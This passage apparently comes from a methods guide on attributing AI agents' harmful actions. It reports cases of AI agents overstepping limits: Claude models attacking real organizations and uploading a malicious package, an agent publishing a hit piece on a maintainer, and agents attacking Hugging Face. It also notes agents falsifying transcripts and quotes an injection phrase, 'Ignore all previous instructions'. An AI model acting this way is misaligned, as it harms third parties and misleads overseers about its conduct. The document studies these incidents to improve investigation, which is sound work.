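In many published examples of attribution, the researchers planted the text themselves. Choi and colleagues wrote the forged GitHub comments that misled the coding agents. The calendar entry that Zhang and colleagues traced through three steps came from a test set. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an attribution method finds that an assistant sent private address data to a stranger because of a sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions", which a human reader would have noticed immediately. Such examples don't show how a method performs when there may be no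 planted text to find.

Anthropic's investigation of its own models is a better guide to handling doubt, although it didn't involve an injection. Claude models had attacked real organizations during security exercises after a configuration error connected them to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have believed their targets were simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning.

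In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Much of the new evidence came from reruns with edited logs. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without them. If it had been acting because it believed it was in a simulation, the stronger signs should have made it go ahead less often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route.

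Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, might have attacked a real company because it didn't realize the company was real, or because it assumed it had permission. The edits distinguished between these two explanations.

| Edit to the log | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69 percent |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67 percent |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23 percent |
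| Note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0 percent |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. An investigator could separate E3 from the operator's instructions the same way, by editing one at a time.

The position of an edit can change the answer. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90 percent of runs if the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40 percent if three of the model's own turns followed it. Someone testing an operator's instruction should therefore edit it where it originally stood, because adding a new version just before the send would overstate its effect.

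Anthropic treated its readings of the models' activations as weak support. It said it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But its first verdict relied on this kind of evidence and turned out to be wrong. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training data. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

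A case from outside the labs was left unresolved. In 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the graphics library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's public activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had posted the attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but couldn't tell whether its operator had ordered the post.

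The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the hit piece. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), Shambaugh lists the evidence for three explanations and estimates the odds of each: 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the hit piece, and 5 percent that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand.

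The list is a good model because it gives separate evidence for each explanation. Fifty-nine hours of steady activity makes a human author unlikely, but an agent would work that way with or without an order to retaliate, so the pattern barely helps distinguish the first two explanations. The operator's messages and the edit history of the agent's personality file could have helped, but the operator's account was unverified and the only activity logs came from GitHub.

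Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak in the personality file, which contained instructions not to "stand down" and to "call things out." His list of explanations has no separate entry for text planted by a stranger, though the agent had read plenty of outside material, including posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An attribution report should test that possibility or list it as not excluded.

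### What a report should state

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets a good standard for describing the conditions of an investigation. It examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators state the dates they covered, how long they worked at OpenAI, what was out of scope, who could redact the text and whether the redactions affected their conclusions. They also disclose that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

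An attribution report needs the same information about access and the state of the record, followed by:

- The exact call or argument in question, and the wording that did or didn't authorize it.
- Every test, including those that found nothing, with the model version, the restart point, the edited text and the counts.
- The controls, including how often unchanged reruns repeated the recorded action.
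- The error rates, and whether they come from this agent or from a benchmark.
- The alternatives that the tests did not exclude.

For the running case, the central finding might read as follows, with invented results for the controls:

> The assistant sent the contract because of a request in E3. Neither the user nor the operator had authorized the send. The assistant sent the contract again in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns, but in none of the 20 where we neutralized E3's request and kept the address. It also sent it in 14 of 20 reruns when we reworded the lunch invitation in the same way, and in 14 of 20 when we removed the operator's instructions. The true rate without E3's request could be as high as 14 percent. Even at that rate, there is at least an 80 percent chance that the recorded send depended on the request, assuming the request never discouraged a send. We did not have the model's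 weights and could not rule out a backdoor that E3 triggered. The client's auditors deny writing E3, but we have not identified its sender.
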